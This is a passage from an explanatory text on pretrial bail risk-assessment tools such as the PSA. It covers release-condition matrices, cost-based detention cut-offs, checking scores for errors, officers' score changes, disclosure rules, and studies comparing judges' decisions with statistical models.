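| Level 2 | ROR | ROR | PRL1 | PRL1 | PRL2 | – |
| Level 3 | – | PRL1 | PRL1 | PRL1 | PRL2 | – |
| Level 4 | – | PRL2 | PRL2 | PRL2 | PRL3 | PRL5 |
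| Level 5 | – | PRL3 | PRL3 | PRL3 | PRL4 | PRL5 |
| Level 6 | – | – | PRL5 | PRL5 | PRL5 | PRL5 |

The 21-year-old shoplifting suspect from the earlier example is at level 4 for missing court and level 5 for a new arrest, and so gets PRL3. The 23-year-old man with the same record gets PRL2, which means two phone contacts a month. Neither gets a cash bail recommendation, because no cell contains one.

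Dane County's framework did include cash bail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) lists four possible outputs: a signature bond, or cash bail of up to $500, of $501 to $2,500, or of more than $2,500. The PSA's scoring rules are the same everywhere, so the 21-year-old would have the same levels in both places. But a county with Dane's options could assign cash bail to those levels, and if he could not pay, he would wait for trial in jail.

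*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), which uses the Dane framework as its example, explains that the grid applied only if the person had no serious violent charge, no violence flag and no extradition, and that fixed rules covered all other cases.

Recommendations can be harsher or more lenient than the decisions judges make on their own. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in four Utah counties. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA, judges set cash bail when the framework would have recommended release on recognizance. In only 5.0% did they release someone against the recommendation it would have made. In Dane County, by contrast, the framework was harsher than the judge. The judges differed as well as the tables, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the tables, but it does show that "the PSA's recommendation" does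 not mean the same thing in every county.

### Who fills in the cells

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the PSA's publisher, advises counties to form a team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, and staff from pretrial, jail, court and victim services. Under APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the team chooses a release level for each cell of the matrix with a typical person in mind, then decides which conditions go with each level. The choice depends partly on what the county can afford. Utah Courts' *Decision-Making Frameworks (DMFs) by County* says that each county's table reflects the supervision available there, and lists seven counties with customised versions. The release level in a cell may therefore depend on how many officers a county employs as well as how much risk it tolerates.

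The team also starts without local failure rates. In the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, about 90% of people at level 1 succeeded, but a new county can't know whether its own rate is similar until it has used the tool for a while. APPR tells teams to analyse their results and revise the table.

APPR now calls the table a Release Conditions Matrix and says judges should consult it only after deciding to release someone. The matrix leaves out detention because constitutions and statutes determine who is eligible for it. It also leaves out cash bail because studies have not shown that bail improves attendance or safety. California Courts (2024) makes the same distinction for another tool, the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial form, using the score to measure risk and the matrix to manage it. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the U.S. Department of Justice,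 describes a different approach in Mesa County, where the matrix includes a presumption of detention for violent felony charges. APPR also calls its release levels "presumptive", but it means only that they are a starting point, which is weaker than the legal presumption described earlier.

APPR's *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix* (2021), a presentation for Dane County, recommended replacing the old framework and dropping cash bail from it. There was also a legal reason to do so, because Wisconsin law allowed only enough bail to make the person return to court, but the Dane grid used the new-arrest level to help decide whether to recommend cash.

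### The cut-off rule

Suppose a court must either release or detain people whose risk of a new arrest, if released, is p. Let the loss be 1 for a false negative (a release followed by a new arrest) and k for a false positive (detaining someone who would not have been arrested again). Assume for now that detention prevents every new arrest, and that the loss is zero for detaining someone who would have been arrested again.

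Releasing the person then has an expected cost of p, and detaining the person has an expected cost of (1 − p)k. Detention is the better choice if (1 − p)k < p. Adding pk to both sides gives k < p(1 + k), so the court should detain only if

p > k/(1 + k).

| k | Judgement about the two errors | Cut-off if detention prevents every new arrest | Cut-off if it prevents half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | A new arrest is four times as bad as a needless detention | 20% | 33% |
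| 1 | They are equally bad | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | A needless detention is four times as bad as a new arrest | 80% | 89% |

Data can be used to estimate p but not k, and the choice of k can decide the outcome for a whole group. In Multnomah County, 30.1% of people scored at level 5 for risk of a new arrest were arrested again. Under the full-prevention assumption, a court that sets k at 1/4 would detain everyone at that level, while a court that sets k at 1 would release them all.

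The rule also works in reverse. A table that recommends detention for a group with risk p implies a k below p/(1 − p). In Multnomah County, 10.1% of people with the PSA's violence flag had a new violent arrest, so detaining everyone with a flag would make sense only if one violent arrest were at least about nine times as bad as one needless detention. Many people would accept that ratio for a shooting, but fewer would for a shove. Commissioner Jason Hanson, who conducted most of the first hearings in the Dane trial, told Greiner and colleagues that the PSA's definition of violence covered statutes with words such as "shove" but not firing a gun into a building.

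Some tables recommend stricter treatment for serious charges, whatever the score. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, objected that such rules put human intuition back into a tool meant to test it, and that judges can already consider the charge themselves. APPR told Dane County to drop these "bump-ups", although its guide still lets teams add guidance for serious violent charges. A lower cut-off could be justified if a new offence by people facing these charges would do more harm, but that is a judgement about k, and a table that presents it as higher risk misleads the judge.

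### When detention does not prevent the harm

Detention rarely prevents all new arrests, because people who pay cash bail go home and most people in jail eventually get out. The Bureau of Justice Assistance cites research indicating that pre-trial detention can make later offending more likely. If detention prevents only a share e of the new arrests, the cut-off rises to k/(k + e). The last column of the table shows this cut-off when e is one half. If detention prevents no new arrests, no level of risk justifies it under this rule.

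Imai and colleagues argue that a court needs to know what would happen under each decision. They divide people into four groups. "Safe" people would not be arrested again whether or not the judge imposed cash bail, and "hopeless" people would be arrested again either way. "Preventable" people would be arrested again only if released without bail, and "backlash" people only if the judge imposed cash bail, for instance because they lost their job while in jail. An ordinary risk score predicts what happens on release, so it can't separate preventable people from hopeless ones, or safe people from backlash ones.

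Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of 100 people with a 30% risk contains 63 safe, 7 backlash, 15 preventable and 15 hopeless cases. Releasing them all leads to 30 new arrests. Requiring cash bail from all of them leads to 22, but burdens 70 people who would have complied without it. With k = 1/4, the total loss is 22 + 70/4 = 39.5 under bail and 30 under release. The court should release them, even though their risk is above the simple 20% cut-off.

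The triage score is a framework for making such comparisons, but Imai and colleagues did not build a version that courts could use. Nobody can observe which group a person belongs to, because each person receives only one decision. The researchers can still estimate a decision rule's average value if they restrict how the costs combine and assume they have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. The second assumption is plausible in Utah, where judges made the first decision from paper files that the researchers also obtained. It would be harder to defend where lawyers argue in person and the judge can see the accused.

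For missed court dates, the court should also compare detention with cheaper help. One person Faddoul and colleagues interviewed contrasted someone who runs away to Mexico with someone who is homeless and has no phone or calendar. The two may have the same PSA level. A reminder could bring the second person's risk below the cut-off, so a table that offers only release or cash bail leaves out what may be the best option.

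### What "high risk" can hide

"High risk" usually means high compared with other arrested people. If a court detains 100 people from a group with a 30% risk, about 70 would have complied on release. A judge who sees only the label might assume that most would not have complied.

Faddoul and colleagues compiled the actual rates of missed court dates and new arrests among people released in Kentucky. Of those at level 5 for missing court, 26% missed a date, as did 32% of those at level 6. For new arrests, the rates at levels 5 and 6 were 20% and 26%. A court that considered the two errors equally bad would therefore not detain anyone in Kentucky on these levels alone. Faddoul and colleagues expected the rates to be of the right order for detained people too, but could not confirm this because of the selective labels problem.

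The harm from a misleading label depends on what the court attaches to it. Utah Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix*, the customised table for Davis County, uses "high risk" for PRL4 and PRL5, where people get extra reminders and sometimes help getting to court. Someone wrongly given that label loses much less than someone a judge jails because of it. Colours can have a similar effect. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, describes grids that run from green for the least restrictive release to red for the most restrictive. APPR advised Dane County to avoid colours, especially orange and red.

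### The Handoff Tree

Faddoul and colleagues proposed the Handoff Tree, a tool that would print an error rate beside each prediction and leave uncertain cases to the judge. It sorts past defendants into groups using a series of questions, such as whether the person is over 33 and how many court dates they have missed. A new defendant gets the prediction for their group, but the tool never recommends release or detention. If the group's record is too mixed, the tool makes no prediction and the judge decides, perhaps after asking why the person missed court before.

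Their example uses invented data and only two variables. Almost everyone aged 33 to 60 with no missed dates came to court, so the tree makes a confident prediction for that group. People under 33 with one missed date had mixed results, so their cases go to the judge. The tree labels people with four or more missed dates "high risk" with an error rate of 60%, meaning that 60% of them did come to court. It labels people under 33 with no missed dates "very low risk" with an error rate of 13%.

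The proposal deals well with misleading labels, because a judge who reads "high risk, wrong 60% of the time" is unlikely to think that the person will probably fail to appear. It also avoids the false precision of giving every defendant a risk level. But the limits of the "uncertain" category depend on a value judgment. In the example, a high-risk label is allowed to be wrong 60% of the time, so someone must have decided that wrongly calling people risky is more acceptable than wrongly calling them safe. If a court detained everyone labeled high risk, the cut-off rule would imply that a needless detention is at most two-thirds as bad as a missed court date. Faddoul and colleagues acknowledge that setting these limits determines how many people society is willing to jail who would have complied.

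The limits also determine how many cases the tool makes predictions for. If it made them only for groups with a risk below 13% or above 40%, it would leave to the judge any group with the rates Kentucky recorded at levels 5 and 6. Judges most need help with these cases, and leaving them to the judge improves decisions only if the judge does better than the tool would have.

Group size is another choice. If 3 of 10 similar people missed court, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The range would be much narrower if 300 of 1,000 had missed it. When the tool predicts that the person will appear, the proposed error rate is 30% in both cases, so a court would also need to know the group's size.

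Faddoul and colleagues also hoped that printing error rates would reduce racial disparities, but the COMPAS figures suggest that it would do little. Among people with a medium or high COMPAS score, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the printed error rates would have looked similar. Black and white defendants differed much more in the share of people who did not reoffend but had received such a score, and the tree would not print that share.

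### What a court should record

A court that adopts a table should publish which outcome the table predicts and over what period. Greiner and colleagues counted new arrests until the case closed, while Imai and colleagues counted them for two years. A two-year rate is usually higher, so the same cut-off would flag more people.

The court should also publish how bad it considers a needless detention relative to a missed court date, a new arrest and a violent arrest, with a separate ratio for each. Its table of recommendations already implies a limit on each ratio, though officials may be reluctant to state a number. With Multnomah's rates, recommending detention for a level 5 risk of a new arrest would imply that a needless detention is less than 0.43 times as bad as a new arrest, even if detention prevented every arrest.

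The record should name the people who wrote the table and give their reasons. Hanson liked the PSA but gave little weight to the Dane framework, because he doubted it was evidence-based and suspected it came from a debate about community standards with too little time to prepare. A written explanation would have let him check, and would give defence lawyers something specific to challenge.

Finally, the court should state when its grid was last revised, as Utah does for its customised tables. Dane County began using its framework in April 2017 and introduced mandatory text reminders for people under pretrial supervision in May 2018. If the reminders worked, people at a given risk level for missing court were then less likely to miss it than when officials filled in the grid.

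## Checking the score before the judge sees it

Even a carefully written table gives the wrong recommendation if the score is wrong. Software does the arithmetic for the PSA, and APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids officers to do it by hand. But the score depends on nine answers that someone has to find in database records. APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* warns that automation does not ensure that officers interpret those records correctly. Some counties save time by letting software fill in the answers too, but one faulty database connection can then put wrong answers into many reports.

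### A check in six steps

A second officer can check a score before the hearing as follows. Most of the rules come from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), but any tool that scores criminal records needs similar steps.

1. Confirm who the person is. The usual sign of a mistake is a history that does not fit the person's age. In the manual's example, the jail's date of birth makes someone 21 and the state's makes them 31, but they have ten years of adult arrests, so the officer should use the older age. The wrong one would add 2 points for risk of a new arrest.

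2. Match the entries to one another. San Luis Obispo County, California, checks one system for all cases and another for local cases, according to the county probation department's 2021 presentation, so a local conviction could appear in both. Two entries with the same offence and date suggest a duplicate, but they may also be two charges from one case, which the PSA counts separately. Missed court dates work differently. Two warrants for one absence in one case count once, while one absence that affects two cases counts twice. The court's own file is the best way to tell.

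3. Look for cases elsewhere. If the state or national database is down, the officer should not score the person at all. A missing conviction is hard to spot because an incomplete search can look just like a clean record. A warrant from another county may be the only clue. If the officer finds an out-of-state charge but cannot tell whether it is still pending, she leaves it out of the score, though she may tell the court about it if it is recent or serious.

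4. Recompute the score from the records, not from the first officer's answers, which would only repeat any mistake. If the totals differ, comparing the nine answers will show why. Both officers need the same rules. Counties that had already validated the tool locally may keep the 2020 edition, according to APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022). They also need the current list of violent offences. California's, in CPOC's *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (2025), includes some subdivisions of the state's law on crimes against elderly people but not others, so an officer who reads only the section number may misclassify a conviction.

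5. Note what the tool leaves out. A missed court date counts even if the person says they were in hospital, and even if no record shows that the summons reached them. The manual lets officers tell the judge about the hospital stay. If they don't, it may come up only when the defence lawyer mentions it, or not at all.

6. Send the same report to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence. If anyone later finds an error, APPR wants the officer to correct the record and circulate a new report. Lawyers who quote different levels at the hearing are probably reading different versions.

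### One conviction counted twice

Suppose police arrest a 34-year-old man for stealing a bicycle. He has two misdemeanour convictions for assault and served 30 days in jail for the second. He has no pending charges and has never missed court. The county database lists the second assault under the date of his plea, and the state database lists it under the date of his sentence. The officer mistakes the two entries for separate convictions and enters "three or more" violent convictions.

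| Fact | Points for a new arrest: correct record | Points for a new arrest: with the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 | 2 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |
| Level | 3 | 4 |

The extra point leaves him at level 2 for missing court and does not trigger the violence flag. But if the county's table recommends a signature bond at level 3 for a new arrest and $500 cash bail at level 4, the duplicate changes the recommendation from release to cash bail. If the judge follows it and he cannot pay, he stays in jail because of a clerical error. Under the Utah grid shown earlier, the same error would add one phone contact a month.

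The duplicate matters only because the PSA counts violent convictions. A duplicated theft would have made no difference, since the tool records only whether the person has any misdemeanour conviction. An officer with little time should therefore start with the items the PSA counts, violent convictions and recent missed court dates, and with totals close to a change of level. Here 5 is the lowest total that gives level 4, so removing any point would change the recommendation.

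### How pretrial officers fill in and alter scores

Some wrong answers are deliberate. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, and observed officers and bail hearings in eight jurisdictions. Virginia's tool, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), requires an interview in jail and covers topics such as employment and drug use, which leaves officers more room for judgement than the PSA does.

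Some of the variation came from unclear rules. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, even if the work was informal, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The state's manual lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse but doesn't say how far back to look.

Another officer described deliberately changing answers when someone was on the edge of a release recommendation. The officer would "go back and play with" the answers on employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the change if it seemed legitimate.

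Virginia also lets officers override the recommendation openly if they give the court a written reason. State guidelines limit these overrides to 15% of recommendations, but officers can avoid the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances without formally overriding the recommendation. Officers differed on when to depart from the tool. One opposed release in rape cases whatever the tool recommended, so that any decision to release would be the judge's responsibility. Another thought a homeless daily heroin user would be safer in jail, although the tool does not measure the risk of self-harm. A third believed that officers should never override the tool.

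Without an interview, there may also be no score. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had refused interviews, to avoid the work of arranging them. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a note of non-cooperation against the client.

A judge usually departs from a recommendation in court, in front of both lawyers, but an officer changes an answer in an office or a jail, and the report may show only the final version. The judge may then follow a recommendation she believes came from the tool, and a researcher who compares her decision with the report will count it as agreement. Saving every earlier answer, with the officer's name and reason for the change, would make these overrides visible.

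Riley's interviews show how officers alter scores, but not how often, or whether the changes mostly help or harm the accused. The PSA prevents some of this because it needs no interview and APPR prohibits overriding its score. Kentucky goes further by scoring everyone in state-run call centres, which makes training and supervision easier. But its officers also write reports on people's finances, drug history and past conduct, and can use these reports to steer the judge. Elsewhere, the manager of a rural county's pretrial service complained that the state had told counties to use the software's fields in whatever way made most sense to them.

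### Unexplained decisions in Harris County

Problems with records can also make a judge's decisions look arbitrary. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, between 2020 and early 2025. The study modelled the magistrates' own decisions, not a risk tool. In each case, the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, and a secured bond, which does. Most people arrested for misdemeanours in the county go home without a hearing, so these were harder cases, such as domestic violence or a new charge while on release. Magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5% of them.

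The researchers described each magistrate's decisions with small decision trees, built like the Handoff Tree from questions about facts such as age and past warrants. Many different trees can fit the same decisions almost equally well, so an odd result from one tree may be weak evidence about the magistrate. The researchers therefore used a program that finds every tree up to five questions deep that scores within 1% of the best, on a measure that rewards accuracy and simplicity. One magistrate had 7 such trees and another had 1,188. If every tree in a magistrate's set predicted a decision incorrectly, the researchers called that decision unexplainable.

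About 18% of all decisions were unexplainable, with a range of 2% to 33% across magistrates. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and traced all of them to errors on forms, charges in other places, or details that the magistrate knew but the data lacked. On one form, someone had ticked two types of bond, although a magistrate can order only one. In another case, the magistrate granted a personal bond to someone who said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Two family assault cases looked alike in the data but ended differently because the violence in one was much worse.

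Finding an explanation for all 100 cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most hearing notes probably mention something that a database lacks. The researchers did not report reading notes from well-predicted cases for comparison. They also did not report how many of the 100 cases had each cause, so readers cannot tell how many a better records check would have caught.

A risk tool that used only the county's own data would have the same gaps. Comparing forms with the court file can catch wrongly ticked boxes, and a wider search can find charges and time in custody elsewhere. Custody can change a score because the PSA does not count a missed court date if records confirm that the person was in jail at the time. But if the tool records only whether a charge is violent, checking the inputs will not make the score reflect how severe an assault was, so the officer has to report that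 separately. The range of 2% to 33% is not an estimate of how many risk scores are wrong, since the magistrates often had better information than the researchers.

Magistrates may reach different decisions from the same correct report. After removing the unexplainable cases, Manchanda and colleagues could match at least 85% of decisions with a simple tree for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Much of that success probably comes from removing the cases that the trees got wrong, since the best tree had reached 85% for only four magistrates before the removal. The trees also differed between magistrates. Age mattered for all 21, but the trees for two of them gave opposite predictions in 94% of cases where the accused was 24 or younger.

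The researchers also compared similar cases directly and found that the same magistrate decided them alike 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. They call the second figure close to random guessing, but two decisions drawn at random from the whole dataset would match about 71% of the time, because most decisions go the same way. The 55% figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the comparison included far more personal bonds than the dataset did. The magistrates also heard somewhat different mixes of cases. A model predicting the magistrate from the facts of a case was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance. The study is good evidence that magistrates follow different patterns, but its 55% figure is a poor measure of how much they disagree.

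### Why no rule of evidence keeps out a weak score

A party who wants an expert to present a statistical prediction at a federal trial must usually show that it rests on reliable methods, but no such test applies at a bail hearing. Under Rule 1101(d), reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)*, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to sentencing or bail decisions, except for the rules on privilege, which protect communications such as those between lawyer and client. The drafting committee's note, in Justia's *Title 28, Appendix—Rules of Evidence*, cites a bail statute under which information did not have to meet the usual standards of admissibility. State courts, where judges use most of these tools, have their own rules of evidence, many with a similar exception.

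A judge can therefore receive a score that would be hard to get admitted as evidence at a trial. Multnomah County leaves the PSA's weak violence flag out of its reports only because it chose to. Constitutional limits still apply, but the court in *Loomis* held that they did not bar the use of a score even though its formula was secret.

Applying the full rules of evidence to bail hearings would be a poor remedy. A hearing within a day or two of arrest leaves little time for expert witnesses, and strict rules could also exclude a letter proving that someone was in hospital, because its author is not in court to answer questions. Idaho instead checks the tools in advance. The Idaho Supreme Court's *In Re Approval Pre Trial Risk Assessment Tools* (2024) allows courts to consider only approved tools, currently the VPRAI and the PSA, and requires local validation within five years of January 2025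 and every five years after that. These checks could keep out a tool that predicts badly, but they cannot catch an officer's mistake in an individual case, such as counting a conviction twice.

### Contesting a score within minutes

The man with the duplicated assault may be the only person at the hearing who knows that he has two violent convictions, not three. His word can't change the score, because the PSA's rules exclude self-reported information. His lawyer needs the court file for the second assault, which would show a single charge, along with the officer's nine answers, the records behind them and the county's table of recommendations. She can then tell the judge that the correct total is 4, which gives level 3, and that the table recommends release at that level. The arithmetic takes a minute with a points chart such as *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the National Association of Criminal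 Defense Lawyers (NACDL). Finding the court file may take much longer, so she needs the report before the hearing starts.

Courts differ widely on when the defence lawyer gets the risk report. Montana sends it to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence at least two hours before the hearing, according to the Montana Office of Court Administrator's *Facts about the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2024). In Virginia, Riley found that judges and prosecutors could see the report in advance, while officers circulated it generally only at the first hearing. According to Utah Courts' *PSA FAQs*, judges there have the report within 24 hours of arrest, when deciding whether the police had probable cause, but the lawyers can see it only once prosecutors file charges, typically three or four days after arrest. If the judge also decides on release at the probable cause stage, the defence cannot correct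 the score until the accused has spent several days in jail.

Idaho has the strongest disclosure law among these states. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw (2024), lets a party review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score if the court has considered it, and bars developers and users from claiming trade secrecy. *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, called it the first state law of its kind. Access to the defendant's own data matters more here than access to the formula, because the PSA's public formula would not show that an officer had counted one assault twice.

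The right to see the data does not guarantee that anyone can correct it in time. An officer at the hearing or on the phone could check the court file and issue a new score immediately. If the file is unavailable, the defense lawyer can show the judge the recommendation with and without the unconfirmed conviction and ask her not to base cash bail on that conviction. Delaying the hearing would give everyone more time to check, but the accused would usually spend that time in jail.

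## Weighing the score against the other evidence

A judge with a correct score must still decide how much the other evidence should change it. A prosecutor may describe a threat that appears in no database, or a lawyer may produce a letter from a hospital. Probability theory gives a rule for combining a new fact with a score. Judges seldom do the calculation, but the rule shows how they can misweigh evidence, and researchers have tried to measure how often they do.

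### Adding a new fact

Suppose a score puts a man's risk of a new arrest at 20%, and the judge then learns that he has threatened the person who reported him. How much this should change the estimate depends on the threat's likelihood ratio, which is the share of people who make such threats among those who would be arrested again, divided by the share among those who would not. Both shares should come from people with the same score.

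If the judge released 100 such people, 20 would have a new arrest, and 12 of those 20 (60%) have made a threat. Of the other 80, 16 (20%) have made a threat. The likelihood ratio is 60%/20%, or 3. Altogether 28 people have made a threat, and 12 of them would have a new arrest, so the man's risk is 12/28, or 43%.

Odds give the same answer faster. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The rule is

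odds after the new fact = odds before it (the prior odds) × likelihood ratio.

Here that gives odds of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which convert to a probability of 0.75 / 1.75 = 43%. A ratio below 1 lowers the risk, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, however alarming the fact is. The result also depends on the starting risk, so the same threat from a man whose score put him at 5% would raise his risk only to 14%.

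Judges rarely have measured ratios for the facts they hear, so they would have to guess. But the rule does define what they would be guessing, which is how much more common a fact is among people with this score who fail than among people with the same score who comply.

### Counting the record twice

Suppose the judge next considers the man's criminal record. Among arrested people, a record like his is twice as common in those who are arrested again as in those who are not, so she applies a ratio of 2. If she regards a needless detention and a new arrest as equally bad, her cut-off is 50%.

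| Step | Odds | Risk | Decision with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.25 | 20% | Release |
| Add the threat (ratio 3) | 0.75 | 43% | Release |
| Add the criminal record (ratio 2) | 1.5 | 60% | Detain |

The last step, which sends him to jail, is a mistake because the score already included his record. A ratio of 2 for a criminal record would be right if she had started from the average risk of everyone the police arrest. Among people with the same score, the ratio is close to 1, because those with a clean record must have got their points some other way, such as by being young or having a pending charge.

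A criminal record may still tell a judge something after the score has counted it. The PSA rounds its weights to whole numbers, and its top level for a new arrest covers 9 to 13 points, so a long record can still separate people within a level. The PSA also counts a violent conviction but not who the victim was, so a judge learns something new if she finds out that the earlier victim was the same person as in the current case. She would be double counting only if she raised her estimate because the conviction exists.

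*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found signs of double counting among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's points-based tool already took account of whether someone was on probation or parole. Yet among people with the same detailed score, judges were still about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those on probation or parole. In a simulation where judges followed their usual patterns on the tool's inputs, slightly more of the people released missed court or had a new arrest than under the tool's ranking. So although extra weight could have been sensible if the tool gave probation and parole too few points, the extra weight that judges gave to facts already in the score seems to have done no good overall.

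A typical report may encourage judges to count the same facts twice, because it prints the risk factors beside the score. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* reports a study in which eight sitting judges who used the PSA thought aloud about invented cases. One judge looked at pending charges and missed court dates before the risk levels, which already count both. A judge who gives full weight to the factors and the score counts those facts twice, unlike one who uses the factors in place of the score.

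### What belongs in the adjustment

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between the recorded facts a tool uses, the relevant facts only the judge can see, and noise, meaning vivid cues that predict little or nothing. In a bail hearing, this distinction is a rough guide to what should change the risk estimate.

| Evidence | Examples with the PSA | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the score | Age, pending charge, convictions, missed court dates | None, unless the entry is wrong or its details are unusual |
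| Outside the score and predictive | A credible threat to a witness | Raise or lower it by the likelihood ratio |
| Vivid but uninformative | A violent crime by some other released defendant | None |

Whether a judge should adjust a score for a fact depends on whether the tool has already counted it. Employment is an input to Virginia's VPRAI but not to the PSA, so a judge who hears that someone has lost his job should adjust a PSA score for it but leave a VPRAI score alone. The adjustment also depends on which outcome the score predicts, since having no fixed address might make a missed court date more likely without making a new arrest more likely. If the score report marked which facts the tool had already counted, the judge wouldn't have to remember them.

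The hospital letter from the earlier example is hard to place in the table because it changes the meaning of a fact that the score has already counted. One rough way to account for it is to rescore the man as if he had never missed court. This takes 2 points off his total for missing court, which lowers him from level 4 to level 3, and 1 point off his total for a new arrest, which lowers him from level 5 to level 4. The rescored levels are only an approximation, because the PSA's points for a missed date reflect everyone who missed one, with or without an excuse. But they suggest that a convincing letter should make a difference of one level on each scale.

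Sitting judges respond to information that has almost no bearing on the defendant before them. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had heard the case of someone accused of a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pre-trial release. They had usually not made the decision to release that person. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rates in other, unrelated cases fell by 5.4 percentage points, then returned to normal. The drop was concentrated among people whom the tool recommended releasing.

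Judges may also weigh fewer facts than they think. In experiments by Dhami and Ayton (2001), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, a simple rule based on only two facts best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the judges. Simple rules can predict quite well, so the decisions need not be bad. But a judge who relies mainly on two facts may overlook a third, which could be the only fact in the file that the score missed.

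### Judges and a prediction model in New York

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). They trained a research model, built from many decision trees and never shown to the judges, on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers chose bail partly because the law limited judges to considering risk, so a judge's poor results were more likely to reflect poor predictions than some other aim, such as punishment.

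Researchers have partly got around the selective labels problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict judge and a lenient judge each hear 100 cases. The strict judge releases 80 people, of whom 14 miss court, and the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 17 miss court. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two groups of 100 should be alike.

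The researchers can then take the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose behaviour they know, and have the model choose the 10 riskiest to detain. If 5 of those 10 missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did. The model has matched the strict judge's release rate with 12 missed court dates instead of 14, and the researchers have not had to guess how a detained person would have behaved. The method does not work for people whom even the most lenient judges detain. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about what the judges might have known.

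In the simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. A court could not achieve both in full, because releasing more people gives up some of the reduction in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates. Both figures assume that judges follow the model in every case, which no court that treats scores as advice can expect. They are best read as an upper limit on what better prediction could have achieved in New York at that time.

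The pattern of the judges' errors is more useful than the size of the simulated gain. The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The additional people jailed by strict judges came from every level of risk, not just the next-riskiest group. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than they did, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

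Judges may have aims that do not appear in the data, such as sparing young people from jail. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out when a judge's decisions reveal prediction errors regardless of her aims and private information, within certain limits. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied this test to the same New York data.

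The test detects decisions that no single risk cut-off could explain. Suppose a judge releases some people over 25 from the riskiest tenth, and 45% of them miss court. She also detains some people over 25 from the safest tenth, of whom at most 20% would have missed court, judging by what happened when more lenient judges released similar people. She is therefore accepting some risks of at least 45% while refusing others of at most 20%. Information missing from the database would not justify this, because the percentages already describe the people she chose using that information.

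Among the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least five (20%) failed the test on missed court dates. That figure rises to eight if the researchers let a judge's cut-off vary with race and felony charges instead of race and age. When they counted new arrests as well as missed dates, at least 16 judges (64%) failed. The other judges may also have made errors, since the test detects only errors that no permitted explanation could account for.

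The result depends on which explanations the researchers allow. They let the cut-off vary with a few recorded characteristics, but a judge might also be reluctant to jail parents of small children. If such parents missed court more often, the researchers would mistake her mercy for poor prediction.

The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. Their clearest errors all involved people in the safest or riskiest fifth, and the researchers detected none in the middle. This gives some support to the Handoff Tree's approach of predicting clear cases and leaving uncertain ones to the judge. One judge in the think-aloud study already worked roughly this way, accepting PSA levels of 1 and 6 and looking into the individual risk factors at levels 3 to 5.

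Rambachan and Ludwig also simulated replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule. The rule often did better than those judges, but it did no better or did worse across a wide middle range of views about how harmful a needless detention is. New York has since changed its bail law, so neither set of results describes its courts today.

### A city where most judges did worse than the tool

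Angelova and colleagues studied judges who saw a risk score, so their results are more relevant to advisory scores than those of the New York studies. Their data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended detention for anyone at the highest of six risk levels for a new arrest and release for everyone else. Judges could override its recommendation for any reason.

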